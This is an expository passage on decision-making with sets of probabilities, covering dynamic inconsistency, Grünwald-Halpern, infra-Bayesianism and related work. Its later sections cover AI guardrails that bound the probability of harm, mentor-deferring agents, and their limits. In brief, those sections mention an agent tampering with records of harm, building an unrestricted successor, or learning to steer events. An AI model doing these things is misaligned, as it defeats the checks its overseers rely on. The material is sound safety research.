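The planner never acts on its new preference, which is to open the left door at a right lead of two instead of three. To reach a right lead of two, the lead must first pass through zero, where the range is again 0.3 to 0.7 and plan 3/3 is again best. At a right lead of two, the worst prior is 0.7, and listening further guarantees 6.98, while opening the left door guarantees only 2.55. The planner therefore follows plan 3/3 and opens a door at a lead of three on either side.

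If the planner had to settle the rest of its plan after the first sound, the reversal would lower the value it achieves. It would follow plan 2/3 after a left sound and plan 3/2 after a right one, and this procedure would be worth 4.99 wherever the tiger is, compared with 5.16 for plan 3/3. Each switch seems to add 0.09 when the planner makes it, but a plan that includes both is worth 0.17 less.

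### A reversal that costs something

Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, give an example where the planner does act on its new preference. Someone has to predict a quantity that is either 0 or 1, and knows that 1 has probability 2/3. Before predicting, they see a signal that may be related to the quantity in any way. A wrong prediction gives a loss of 1. The doctor who knows how common flu and tuberculosis are, but not how either depends on a patient's address, is in this position if flu has probability 2/3.

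Under the worst-case rule, the doctor plans in advance to diagnose flu whatever the address. This diagnosis is wrong one time in three under every distribution in the set. No other rule can guarantee a smaller loss, because the set includes a distribution in which the address is unrelated to the disease.

Then the doctor reads the address. Whatever it is, the probability of flu now ranges from 0 to 1, the most extreme form of dilation. Each diagnosis is certain to be wrong under some distribution in the set. Tossing a fair coin between them has an expected loss of 1/2, so a doctor who follows the rule now tosses the coin. The expected loss is then 1/2 instead of 1/3 under every distribution in the set, and the doctor could have foreseen this before reading the address.

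The loss can be much larger. Another of their examples, with its small parameter ε set to 0.01, has only two possible distributions. Under distribution A, the signal is 0 with probability 0.99, and the quantity is 1 with probability 0.99 after signal 0 but only 0.01 after signal 1. Distribution B is the same with the two signals swapped. Always predicting 1 is wrong about 2 percent of the time under either distribution. But after updating on signal 0, the probability of 1 is 0.99 under A and 0.01 under B, so the worst-case rule is again to toss a coin, which is wrong half the time.

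The planner has ignored that signal 0 was 99 times more probable under A than under B. Updating each distribution separately gives its new predictions but discards how probable the signal was under it.

### Two games against nature

Grünwald and Halpern explain the reversal with two games. In both, an opponent they call a bookie picks a distribution from the set to make the planner lose as much as possible. The bookie has the same role as nature in the games used to compute robust plans.

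In the *early game*, nature picks the distribution, chance draws the signal from it, and the planner acts. The planner's best strategy in this game is the plan that is best in advance. In the *late game*, nature and the planner both see the signal, nature picks any distribution under which the signal is possible, and the planner acts. The best strategy here is the choice the planner would make after updating every prior in the set.

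The reversal appears when the planner guards against the early game before seeing the signal and against the late game afterwards. Within either game alone, the best plan stays the same. In the early game, the planner should keep to its advance plan after seeing the signal, and in the late game it should intend from the start to toss the coin.

The two-door problem is an early game, because nature chooses the prior before the first sound. So is the doctor's problem, because the connection between address and disease doesn't change when the doctor reads the address. The late game fits problems where the opponent can respond to what has happened so far.

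This answer has practical limits. As Grünwald and Halpern say, most planners face no opponent and prepare for the worst only because the set is all they know. For them, the games show which worst case they are guarding against, but not what they should believe after seeing the signal. The doctor who knows the address may still feel that flu could be very improbable for this patient, and the only defense of the advance plan is that it was the best rule for all patients together.

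### Paying not to know

I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of a planner that has a single prior and can't influence the states, since the planner could always ignore the information. The theorem assumes that the planner will carry out the plan it made for using the information. With a single prior it will, because the plan is still best once the information arrives.

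The worst-case doctor who chooses again after each observation can't rely on this. The doctor expects a loss of 1/3 without the address and knows that the loss will be 1/2 with it, so the doctor should be willing to accept an extra loss of up to 1/6 of that from a wrong diagnosis to avoid learning the address. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld made this point in 2004, and Grünwald and Halpern report that he saw it as evidence against choosing by the worst case after each observation.

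Comparing the fair coin with the tiger's door has the same effect. Before the planner hears whether they match, heads has probability exactly one half, so a ticket that costs 0.45 and pays 1 on heads has an expected gain of 0.05. After it hears either answer, the probability of heads ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, so the lowest expected gain is −0.15 and the planner won't buy. It would therefore pay up to 0.05 extra to buy the ticket before hearing the answer.

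Refusing to listen is sensible for a planner that knows it will choose again and cannot commit to its plan. If the doctor could be sure of following the advance rule, reading the address would do no harm, because the rule ignores it. The planner accepts a loss to keep its later choice from overriding its plan.

The doctor should ignore the address because the set contains every possible connection between address and disease. If the set contained a single distribution, the doctor should use everything the address reveals. Whether a reversal occurs also depends on the payoffs. Grünwald and Halpern show that the best rule in advance and the best choice afterwards are the same if the two values are equally likely and the loss from a wrong prediction is twice as large when the signal differs from the quantity.

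### Committing to the original plan

The simplest remedy is to calculate the plan once and carry it out without recalculating. A program can easily store plan 3/3 as a rule about leads and open a door when the lead reaches three, whatever the worst case looks like along the way. The guarantee of 5.16 then holds, because it applies to that complete rule.

People find it harder to keep to a plan. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, mention a drug regulator that publishes an approval rule and then rejects a drug that meets it, and a researcher who commits to one method of analysis but switches because the results look too noisy. Both see a reason to deviate, and must either act against their present judgement or give up the plan's guarantee.

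A committed planner also needs instructions for everything that can happen. Plan 3/3, for example, doesn't tell the two-door planner what to do after hearing a third kind of sound. A robot that replans after every step can handle surprises, but it risks the doctor's mistake if it applies the worst-case rule to its updated set each time.

### Enlarging the set until it is rectangular

Another remedy is to change the set so that no reversal can occur. Epstein and Schneider (2003) proved that a planner that uses the worst-case rule at every stage is consistent exactly when each of its sets is rectangular and it updates them by applying Bayes' rule to every prior. A set is *rectangular* if combining the probabilities of the observations from one distribution in the set with the predictions after each observation from others always gives a distribution in the set. The worst case after a left sound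 then doesn't restrict the worst case after a right one, so planning backwards stage by stage gives the same result as planning in advance.

Their result matches the one for a single prior, where consistency requires only Bayes' rule. Grünwald and Halpern prove a similar theorem about choices. If the set is rectangular, every rule that is best after updating is also best in advance, whatever the payoffs. If every distribution in the set also gives every observation positive probability, then every rule that is best in advance is also best after updating.

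A set that is not rectangular can be made so by adding all the missing combinations, which gives its *rectangular hull*. Suppose the set has two distributions for a signal and a quantity. Whatever the signal, the quantity is 1 with probability 1/3 under the first distribution and 2/3 under the second. The hull also contains a distribution in which the quantity is 1 with probability 1/3 after one signal and 2/3 after the other, so the signal is informative under this distribution although it was uninformative under both original ones.

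In the two-door problem, the hull lets nature use the prior of 0.3 whenever left sounds are ahead and 0.7 whenever right sounds are ahead. The planner's best response is still to listen until either side leads by three, but the planner assigns this behaviour a much lower value.

| Plan 3/3 under | Chance of opening the tiger's door | Average number of listens | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
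| The original prior set | 0.55% | 4.24 | 5.16 |
| Its rectangular hull | 1.27% | 4.86 | 3.75 |

The lower value would affect the planner's decision if there were a better alternative. If leaving paid 4 instead of 0, the planner would listen with the original set, since plan 3/3 guarantees 5.16, but would leave immediately with the hull.

Some of the added distributions contradict what the planner knows. In one, the prior is 0.3 after a first left sound and 0.7 after a first right sound, so the first sound comes from the tiger's side only 71 percent of the time, although the planner knows the correct figure is 85 percent. In the doctor's problem, the hull contains every possible distribution, so the doctor loses the knowledge that flu has probability 2/3. With the hull, the doctor is consistent only because tossing a coin looks best from the beginning.

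Lim found that the distortion can increase with the quality of the evidence. In the example of a policy studied in one population and used in another, the government believes that the average effect is zero, so approving the policy whatever the study finds has a worst expected loss of zero. If the study is correct with probability p, the worst expected loss over the hull is 2p − 1, which rises from zero for a study no better than a coin toss to 1 for a perfect one. A government that approves policies when the loss is zero would reject this one because it expected data about it.

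The hull also depends on which observations the planner expects and in what order. A set that is rectangular for one sequence of sounds may not be for another, so a planner who unexpectedly learns something else has no guarantee that the original plan is still best. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, by Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff, notes that Epstein and Schneider had to limit the events on which their planner could update, because otherwise the set would have to be a single prior.

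### Updating in a way that depends on the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, keep the original set of priors and change how the planner updates it. After an observation, the planner applies Bayes' rule to only some of the priors, chosen so that the plan that was best in advance is still best. This works for any event the planner might learn that had nonzero probability, and it is compatible with the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn.

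After a left sound in the two-door problem, the planner could drop all priors that give "left" a probability below 0.353. The lowest remaining probability of "left" after the sound is then 0.756, and at that belief no plan is better than continuing with 3/3. Similarly, the doctor would keep only the distributions under which flu is still at least as probable as tuberculosis at this address.

The choice of priors to drop depends on the payoffs and the plan, so two planners with the same bounds who hear the same sounds can end up with different beliefs about the tiger because they care about different prizes. This is strange for beliefs, though less so if the set of priors is only a device for making choices. The calculation is manageable, and Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011) provide algorithms for it in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs*.

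Lim and Park describe the extreme case, where the planner keeps one prior. A worst-case plan is usually the best reply to some *least favourable prior*, which nature would choose in the early game. They prove that if the planner updates only that prior, the plan's instruction remains best after every observation possible under the prior. In the two-door problem, the even prior is least favourable. After a left sound it becomes 0.85, where the best plan is 2/4, the continuation of plan 3/3.

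The least favourable prior is not what the planner believes. When the prize behind the left door rises from 10 to 12, this prior moves to 0.651, although the planner has learned nothing new about the tiger. Lim and Park suggest that, after seeing the data, the planner should ask whether it is reasonable to act as if the updated least favourable prior were true. If it isn't, the guarantee that justified the plan in advance is a poor reason to follow the plan now.

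They also propose a planner that has exact probabilities for the data but not for the states. It decides how it will choose after each possible result, possibly using a worst case, and evaluates its plan by averaging over the results. Since it foresees its later choices, it never reverses them. An economist, for example, may well have a good idea of what studies of cash transfers tend to find without having a prior over everything that could explain the findings. The two-door planner can't use this method without giving up its bounds, because the sounds have known accuracy, so an exact probability for a left sound implies an exact prior.

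### Counting the value of what did not happen

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, developed *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning and decision-making that uses the worst-case rule. It updates every prior but, unlike ordinary updating, also keeps the probability that each prior gave to the observation and the value the planner would have received under that prior if the observation had been different.

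Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) gives an example in which you see how a fair coin lands and then say "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments, and you have no probabilities for them. In COPY, you get 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, you get 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever you say. If it lands heads, you get 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

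Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails is clearly right. Suppose it lands heads. Someone who updates both environments sees that one rewards "heads" with 1 and the other rewards "tails" with 1, so the two answers look equally good. But the tails branch would have contributed 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. With these amounts included, "heads" is worth 1 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, and "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75. The lowest values are 0.25 and 0.5, so "tails" is better, as it was before the coin landed. (The comparison leaves out random choices, which Appel and Kosoy exclude from their theory at this stage.)

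The theory replaces each prior with a pair (m, b). The measure m is a probability distribution multiplied by a weight, and b is a fixed amount of value. A plan's value under the pair is its expected value under m plus b, and the planner looks for the plan with the highest minimum value over all the pairs. When an observation arrives, the planner removes from m everything that the observation rules out and adds to b the value that the removed part would have had. At the end, it rescales all the pairs together, which leaves the ranking of plans unchanged, instead of rescaling each m separately to sum to 1.

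In the two-door problem, take the planner that has just heard a left sound and would have continued with plan 3/3 after a right one:

| Prior on "left" | Weight (chance of a left sound) | Stored value of the right-sound branch | Total if it keeps to 3/3 | Total if it switches to 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 4.24 | 6.16 | 6.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.64 | 1.92 | 6.16 | 5.95 |

The lowest total is 6.16 if the planner keeps to 3/3 and 5.95 if it switches, so it has no reason to switch. (The totals don't subtract the penalty of 1 already incurred for listening.) Under the prior of 0.3, switching gains a little, but that is the prior under which the planner had most to gain from a right sound. Without the stored values, the planner takes only the gain from switching into account.

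As with Hanany and Klibanoff's rules, the update depends on the payoffs. The planner must also know what it would have done in the cases that didn't arise, and what that would have been worth. Kosoy says that Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent update in 1993, and that infra-Bayesianism is new in combining it with the theory of how agents learn by acting.

Kosoy and Appel wanted a theory for agents whose world is too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe exactly. A set of distributions can express a partial regularity, such as "every other bit is 0", and leave the other bits unspecified. They also apply the theory to environments that predict the agent. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1 million only if a predictor foresaw that the agent would take the opaque box alone. Each possible prediction becomes one environment in the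 set, and the agent receives an infinite reward if its action proves the prediction wrong. The worst-case environment is therefore always one whose prediction is correct. Taking one box then gives $1 million and taking both gives $1,000, so the agent takes one box.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this kind. It stores only the corners of its set of pairs, which is enough because the update maps straight lines to straight lines and so creates no new corners. In tests where some probabilities were unknown, the agent had lower worst-case regret than standard learning agents, and it took one box in Newcomb's problem. The implementation covers only decisions with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, so it doesn't yet handle planning problems like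 the two doors, where one action prepares for the next.

### Rules that keep several options

The reversals so far come from ranking plans by their lowest value. A planner that uses E-admissibility, which keeps every plan that is best under at least one prior, doesn't have this problem. If a plan is best under a prior p, its continuation after an observation is best under p updated on that observation, by the argument for a single prior. The updated p belongs to the updated set, so the continuation is still E-admissible. The doctor who planned to diagnose flu can still do so after reading the address, because some of the remaining distributions make flu the more probable disease.

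Seidenfeld contrasted the two rules on free information. Good's theorem applies under each prior in the set, so a plan that pays to avoid free information is worse under every prior than the best plan that accepts it. An E-admissible planner therefore won't pay. De Cooman and Troffaes found a similar difference in computing optimal plans. For systems whose movements are known but whose gains are uncertain, planning backwards from the end finds all the plans that are optimal under maximality or E-admissibility, but it can fail for the worst-case rule, as their example with β and γ shows.

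E-admissibility permits too many combinations of choices. After either sound, the planner may continue as plan 3/2, 3/3 or 2/3 would. The updated list therefore allows it to follow 3/2 after a left sound and 2/3 after a right one, a combination worth 4.99 on either side. Each choice is best under some prior, but no prior makes both best, and plan 3/3 is better wherever the tiger is. De Cooman and Troffaes's method avoids this in their setting by testing the combined plans again at every stage. A planner that chooses as it goes has to remember which of the original plans it is following and keep to it. Unlike the committed worst-case planner, it can do this without ever breaking its own rule.

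## What is guaranteed if the true hypothesis has at least a given prior probability?

The guarantees so far have been about expected values, which average over where the tiger might be. A lower bound on a prior also gives a guarantee for where the tiger actually is. The planner needs only one prior for this, which must give the true hypothesis a probability of at least w. A *hypothesis* is a complete account of how the observations arise, such as "the tiger is on the left, and 85 percent of the sounds come from its side". In the two-door problem, every prior in the set gives the true side at least 0.3, so w is 0.3 whichever prior the planner uses.

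### What a share of the prior guarantees

The planner's probability for an event is the average of the probabilities that the hypotheses give it, weighted by the prior. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, calls this average a Bayes mixture and writes it as ξ. If μ is the true hypothesis, then for every event E

ξ(E) ≥ w · μ(E),

because w · μ(E) is one term of the average and the other terms can't be negative. Hutter calls this property *dominance*. Dividing by w gives μ(E) ≤ ξ(E)/w. With w = 0.1, an event to which the mixture gives probability 0.001 has a true probability of at most 0.01. The worst case occurs when all the other hypotheses rule the event out and the true one accounts for the entire 0.001.

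The event can be the outcome of a whole plan. Under a prior of 0.7 on "left", plan 2/3 opens the tiger's door with probability 0.013. If the tiger is on the right, which has prior probability 0.3, the plan therefore opens the tiger's door with probability at most 0.013/0.3 = 0.043. The exact probability is 0.031.

Dominance also limits how much worse the planner predicts than someone who knows the truth. A forecaster's *log loss* is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to what then happened. Over any sequence of observations, the planner's total log loss exceeds that of someone who knows the truth by ln(μ/ξ), where μ is the true probability of the whole sequence and ξ is the probability the planner gave it. Dominance makes this difference at most ln(1/w), which is 2.30 for w = 0.1, however long the sequence is.

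That limit follows from Bayes' rule. The posterior of the true hypothesis is w · μ/ξ, so the excess penalty so far is always ln(posterior/w). A posterior can't exceed 1, so the excess can't exceed ln(1/w). For example, if a planner has an even prior and the tiger is on the left, the planner gives the first left sound a probability of 0.5, while someone who knew the tiger's place would give it 0.85. The excess is then ln(0.85/0.5) = 0.53. The limit is ln 2 = 0.69, so if the posterior later approaches 1, the later sounds add only 0.16 in total.

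The mixture's good predictions lead to good decisions. Hutter considers someone who makes a choice at every step, loses between 0 and 1 each time, and always picks the option with the lowest expected loss under the mixture. The square root of their total expected loss is at most √(2 ln(1/w)) higher than it would be if they knew the true hypothesis. For w = 0.1 this difference is 2.15, so if knowing the true hypothesis would mean a loss of 100, the mixture's loss is at most 148, and if it would mean 10,000, the mixture's is at most 10,434. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* shows that such bounds can't be improved without further assumptions. These results assume that choices don't influence what happens next, as opening a door can.

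### Why the truth keeps its share

The bound x/w applies to probabilities the planner computed before any observation. After some observations, the true hypothesis's weight in the planner's mixture is its posterior, which misleading evidence may have lowered. The planner can't look this weight up because it doesn't know which hypothesis is true, but with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true hypothesis never falls below δ · w. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) takes this result from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021).

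The proof follows the quantity W = 1/posterior, which starts at 1/w and grows when the evidence misleads. An observation o multiplies W by ξ(o)/μ(o), where both probabilities take the earlier observations into account. Since o really occurs with probability μ(o), the average multiplier is

Σ μ(o) · ξ(o)/μ(o) = Σ ξ(o) ≤ 1.

So W never increases on average, which makes it a *supermartingale*. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a stock that nobody can expect to make money by holding.

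Suppose someone buys the stock at 1/w and sells it if its price ever reaches 1/(δw), which is 1/δ times as much. If the probability of that were above δ, the expected proceeds would exceed the purchase price, which is impossible. So the probability is at most δ, which is *Ville's inequality*. W reaches 1/(δw) exactly when the posterior has fallen to δw, so the posterior ever falls that low with probability at most δ.

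In the two-door problem with the tiger on the left and a prior of 0.3 on "left", W starts at 3.33. A left sound lowers it to 1.41 and a right sound raises it to 14.2. The average is 0.85 × 1.41 + 0.15 × 14.2 = 3.33, equal to the starting value. For δ = 0.05 the floor is 0.015. The posterior on "left" is 0.070 when right sounds lead left sounds by one and 0.013 when they lead by two, so it falls below the floor only if right sounds ever lead by two. By the gambler's ruin formula with no upper barrier, the chance of that is (3/17)², or 3.1 percent, which is within the permitted 5 percent.

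The floor can't be much higher in general. Bengio and colleagues construct a case with two hypotheses in which the first observation has probability δ under the true hypothesis and probability 1 under the other, and all later observations are equally probable under both. If the true hypothesis has prior w = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, there is a 5 percent chance that its posterior drops to 0.0055 after the first observation and stays there.

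The guarantees weaken at very different rates as w shrinks:

| w | Most total excess log loss | Highest true probability of an event the prior mixture puts at 0.001 | Floor under the truth's posterior, with probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.002 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.1 | 0.0005 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 1 | 0.00005 |
| 0.000001 | 13.82 | 1 | 0.00000005 |

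A planner can predict well even if the true hypothesis had a prior probability of only one in a million, because its total log loss over all predictions is at most 13.8 nats more than if it had known the truth. Ruling out a rare disaster is much harder. If the true hypothesis has a prior of 0.001, an event that the planner considers a one-in-a-thousand chance could be certain.

### Bounds on the probability of harm

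Bengio and colleagues want a *guardrail*, a check that rejects an AI system's proposed action if the action is too likely to cause harm. Nobody knows the true probability of harm, because nobody knows which hypothesis is true. They compare the problem to a committee of experts, one of whom has the right theory. If the members' estimates are averaged, the wrong ones can outweigh the right one. Taking the highest estimate is safe, but members whose theories the evidence has made implausible should be left out.

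If the observations are independent draws from one fixed source, the posterior of the true hypothesis tends to 1. The planner can then use the cautious hypothesis, the one with the largest product of posterior and probability of harm. Once the true hypothesis has the highest posterior, the cautious hypothesis assigns harm at least its true probability, because a hypothesis with a lower posterior can have a larger product only if it assigns harm a higher probability.

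Before that point, the rule can fail. Suppose the true hypothesis has a posterior of 0.1 and gives harm a probability of 0.5, so the product of the two is 0.05. A rival with a posterior of 0.9 that gives harm a probability of 0.1 has a larger product, 0.09, so the planner estimates the risk at 0.1 when it is really 0.5. The theorem guarantees only that the failures eventually stop, and the planner can't tell from the data whether they have.

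An agent's observations usually depend on its own earlier actions, so the assumption of independent draws is often wrong. For dependent data, Bengio and colleagues use the posterior floor. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm is at all times at most 1/(δw) times the largest product, across hypotheses, of posterior and harm probability. This bound is often useless because it can exceed 1.

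Their better bound uses a list of hypotheses. Going from the highest posterior to the lowest, a hypothesis is kept on the list if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all those above it. If α is less than δw, the true hypothesis stays on the list at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The true probability of harm is then at most the highest probability given by any hypothesis on the list.

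Suppose four hypotheses, A to D, have posteriors of 0.9, 0.087, 0.01 and 0.003 and put the probability that an action causes harm at 0.001, 0.02, 0.3 and 0.9. The average over the posterior is 0.008. With δ = 0.05, the bounds depend on w as follows:

| w | α | Hypotheses kept | Bound from the list | Bound from the largest product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.012 | A, B | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.004 | A, B, C | 0.3 | 0.6 |
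| 0.05 | 0.002 | A, B, C, D | 0.9 | 1.2 |

A guardrail that rejects actions with a risk above 0.1 would allow this one if w is 0.25 and reject it if w is 0.1. If A is the true hypothesis, the rejected action was nearly harmless. The safety guarantee comes from taking C into account, so assuming a smaller w protects against more hypotheses but causes more needless refusals.

In the two-door problem, a planner with an even prior has w = 0.5, so with δ = 0.05 it can set α just below 0.025. After a left lead of two, the posterior of "right" is 0.030, and the guardrail still forbids opening the right door. After a lead of three, the posterior is 0.0055, so "right" drops off the list and the guardrail allows opening the door. Plan 3/3 also opens the door at a lead of three, although the guardrail does not depend on rewards.

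The list can also protect against tampering with records of harm. Suppose one hypothesis predicts actual harm and another predicts recorded harm. The two fit the data equally well as long as the recording works, so with a small enough α both very probably stay on the list until the recording first fails. If the first hypothesis counts interference with the records as harm, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to interfere.

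### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Ten hidden yes-or-no settings determine each arm's average payoff, and the agent starts with a uniform prior over the 1,024 combinations. Each payoff varies randomly around its arm's average. The machine explodes, ending the game, if any payoff exceeds the best arm's average. The agent wants high payoffs, but seeking them risks an explosion. The game also ends after 25 rounds or if the guardrail rejects every arm.

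They ran 10,000 games with each of four guardrails. The first used the true probability of an explosion, which a real system wouldn't know. The second used the average over the posterior, the third used the bound for independent data, and the fourth used the list for dependent data.

With α close to 0, the list guardrail rejected almost every arm, so the agent rarely died and earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few arms and the agent often died. When the rejection threshold was as high as 0.1, the agent died so often that it also earned less. At intermediate values of α, the list guardrail did about as well as the average over the posterior, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The guardrail for independent data was about as cautious as the list guardrail with a low α, although its assumptions didn't hold in this game.

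Even the guardrail that used the true hypothesis didn't prevent deaths when it allowed a 10 percent risk of explosion per round, because the chance of an explosion over 25 rounds at that risk is 93 percent.

The experiment also shows that the theorem guarantees little when w is small. With a prior of 1/1,024 on the truth, α must be below 0.00005 for a 95 percent guarantee, and for α above 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. In practice, the list guardrail overestimated the risk far more often than the theorem requires, but mostly for safer arms, where overestimates mattered less. For arms with a true explosion risk of one half, a large α usually led to an underestimate.

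### Agents that ask for help

A guardrail that rejects everything is safe but useless, so Bengio and colleagues suggest a *mentor*, a person or trusted program that can choose an action when the agent is unsure. Cohen and Hutter designed such an agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). It ranks its hypotheses about the world by posterior probability, keeps the top ones until they total at least β, and follows the plan with the best worst case among them. The hypotheses left out have a combined posterior probability below 1 − β. If w is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, then a β of 0.995 keeps the true hypothesis in the group with probability at least 0.95.

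To decide whether to ask for help, the agent samples one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor from its posteriors. It hands control to the mentor if the mentor's value in that world exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. They also prove that, with a high enough β, the agent will very probably never be the first to cause an event from a given class. The designers don't need to know which event in the class to worry about. However, computing the agent's choices is intractable.

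Cohen, Hutter and Nanda apply the same caution to imitation. Their agent keeps a list of models of the person it imitates and takes each action with the lowest probability that any model on the list assigns to it. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives each 0.5, the agent takes the first action with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.3. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks the person to choose. As long as the true model is on the list, the agent is never more likely to take an action on its own than the person would have been.

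In their example, an imitator recommends restaurants to three demanding clients, who quit if the evidence clearly shows that the recommendations don't match their tastes. The imitator has about half a million models of the person who normally does the job. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked this person for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. Clients need a recommendation at about three eighths of the steps, so the person made about 4 percent of the recommendations.

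Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, make an agent cautious without a worst-case rule. The agent maximises expected reward under one very broad prior. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior also allows rewards as low as −L, for some large L. Once the agent has learned to expect good rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. It hands over to a mentor whenever the best value it can expect falls to −1 or lower. It also follows a mentor at random times, less and less often, to learn what the mentor knows.

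One of the two lower bounds on the prior, w, applies to the true environment and limits how often the agent needs help for safety. The expected number of these handovers over the agent's whole life is at most L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w), where γ is the discount factor. With L = 100 and γ = 0.9, this is about 2,300 for w = 0.1 and 13,800 for w = one in a million, so the agent tolerates a tiny w quite well.

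The other lower bound is on the prior probability of bad environments. For any event that a computer program can recognise, the prior includes worlds that match all experience until the event happens and then give a reward of −L forever. The shorter the program, the more prior probability these worlds have. When a new event occurs and their probability reaches 2/(L + 1), about 2 percent for L = 100, the expected value falls to −1 and the mentor takes over. If L is large enough for a given event, the agent is never the first to cause it. Each extra bit in the shortest program that recognises the event doubles the required L, which also doubles the limit on handovers.

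Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's shortfall against its best mentor becomes negligible at almost all times. The 2020 agent had no such rate, and its safety bound was looser because it also depended on how complex the environment is. Like the 2020 agent, the new one can't be computed exactly. It avoids good novelties along with bad ones, so if a short program can recognise a result that no mentor could achieve, the agent can't reach that result. The mentors have to be safe, and nothing prevents the agent from building a successor without its restrictions.

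### A guardrail on a trained predictor

The bounds so far assume that the posterior can be computed. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) studies a neural network trained to approximate it. The network estimates the probability of statements given a fixed dataset. The prior gives positive probability to every causal model that a program can express, and the paper assumes that at least one of these models is correct. Training does not reward the network for the effects of its predictions, because that could train it to steer events.

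The guardrail withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by α or more, compared with withholding it. With α = 0.5, it blocks a prediction that raises the probability of harm from 1 to 2 percent, since the log-odds rise by 0.70, but allows one that raises it from 40 to 50 percent, since the log-odds rise by only 0.41. The guardrail does not account for how dangerous the situation already is, and the paper assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice.

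The simplest safety result applies in the limit of unlimited training, where the network's estimates match the posterior and the guarded system is as safe as one with the exact posterior. The paper has to assume that the exact posterior would be safe over a whole deployment, not just at each release.

The main theorem is about networks that are still imperfect. A network is dangerous if its guarded use would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit. The theorem groups networks by how far their estimates are from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous networks in any group before training, and suppose training multiplies this share by at most C. Then the probability that training produces a dangerous network is at most C · R. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, this probability is at most one in a million.

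The assumption that training multiplies the dangerous share by at most C is the dominance inequality ξ(E) ≥ w · μ(E), applied within a group, with w = 1/C. Here ξ is the distribution before training instead of the mixture, and μ is the distribution after training instead of the truth.

The proof is short, but the strength of the guarantee depends on C and R being small. The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's example, a network guarding a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 dangerous turns for each of 100 users to cause serious harm. If each mistake occurred independently in one network in a hundred, the share of dangerous networks would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But one shared flaw could cause all 10,000 mistakes, and the paper presents the figure only as an illustration. The argument for a small C is that nothing in training rewards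 harm, so training could favour dangerous networks only by accident.

Neither number can be computed in practice. Finding many dangerous networks at the same level of accuracy would disprove a claim that R is small, but failing to find any wouldn't prove it.

The theorem also measures harm under the posterior rather than under the true model. If the posterior chance of a disaster is 0.0001, the true model had a prior of 0.1, and δ = 0.05, the posterior floor allows a true chance of up to 0.02. If the prior was one in a million, the floor puts no limit on the true chance. The paper leaves open whether the data are good enough for the posterior to reflect the dangers.

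### If the truth is not among the hypotheses

All these results fail if w is zero. Bengio and colleagues show this in their 2024 paper with a fair coin and a prior that allows only two opposite biases. The evidence for one bias over the other wanders at random, and the posterior of each comes arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1 infinitely often.

The same can happen in the two-door problem. Suppose the microphone is broken and sounds come from either side with equal chance, but the planner's hypotheses don't include this. Under plan 3/3, the planner listens nine times on average, then opens a door it is 99.5 percent confident is safe. The tiger is behind that door half the time. The plan is worth −54.

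For independent data, the posterior then settles on the hypotheses closest to the truth, if the set contains any. The harm bound still holds under those hypotheses, but the true risk may be higher.

The usual answer is to include more hypotheses. Hutter argues for including every one that a computer can represent, with a prior that halves for each extra bit in its shortest program. The true hypothesis is then almost certainly included, but its prior w may be tiny. If it takes 100 bits to describe, w is about 10⁻³⁰. The limit on excess log loss is a manageable 69, but the bound x/w exceeds 1, and is therefore useless, whenever x is above 10⁻³⁰.

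The problem is milder when the hypotheses lie on a continuous scale, such as every possible accuracy of the microphone. Each exact value has a prior of zero, but nearby values give nearly the same predictions. Hutter shows that the total excess log loss then has no fixed limit but grows very slowly, by about 1.15 for every tenfold increase in the number of observations if one quantity is unknown.

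### Where w comes from

The planner can work out the prior of any hypothesis, but it doesn't know w because it doesn't know which hypothesis is true. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below the prior of the true model, and they concede that designers will have to estimate that prior. The data can sometimes count against the estimate but can't confirm it. For example, if every hypothesis with a prior of at least 0.1 falls below a posterior of 0.005, then either the true hypothesis had a prior below 0.1 or an event with a chance of at most 5 percent has occurred.

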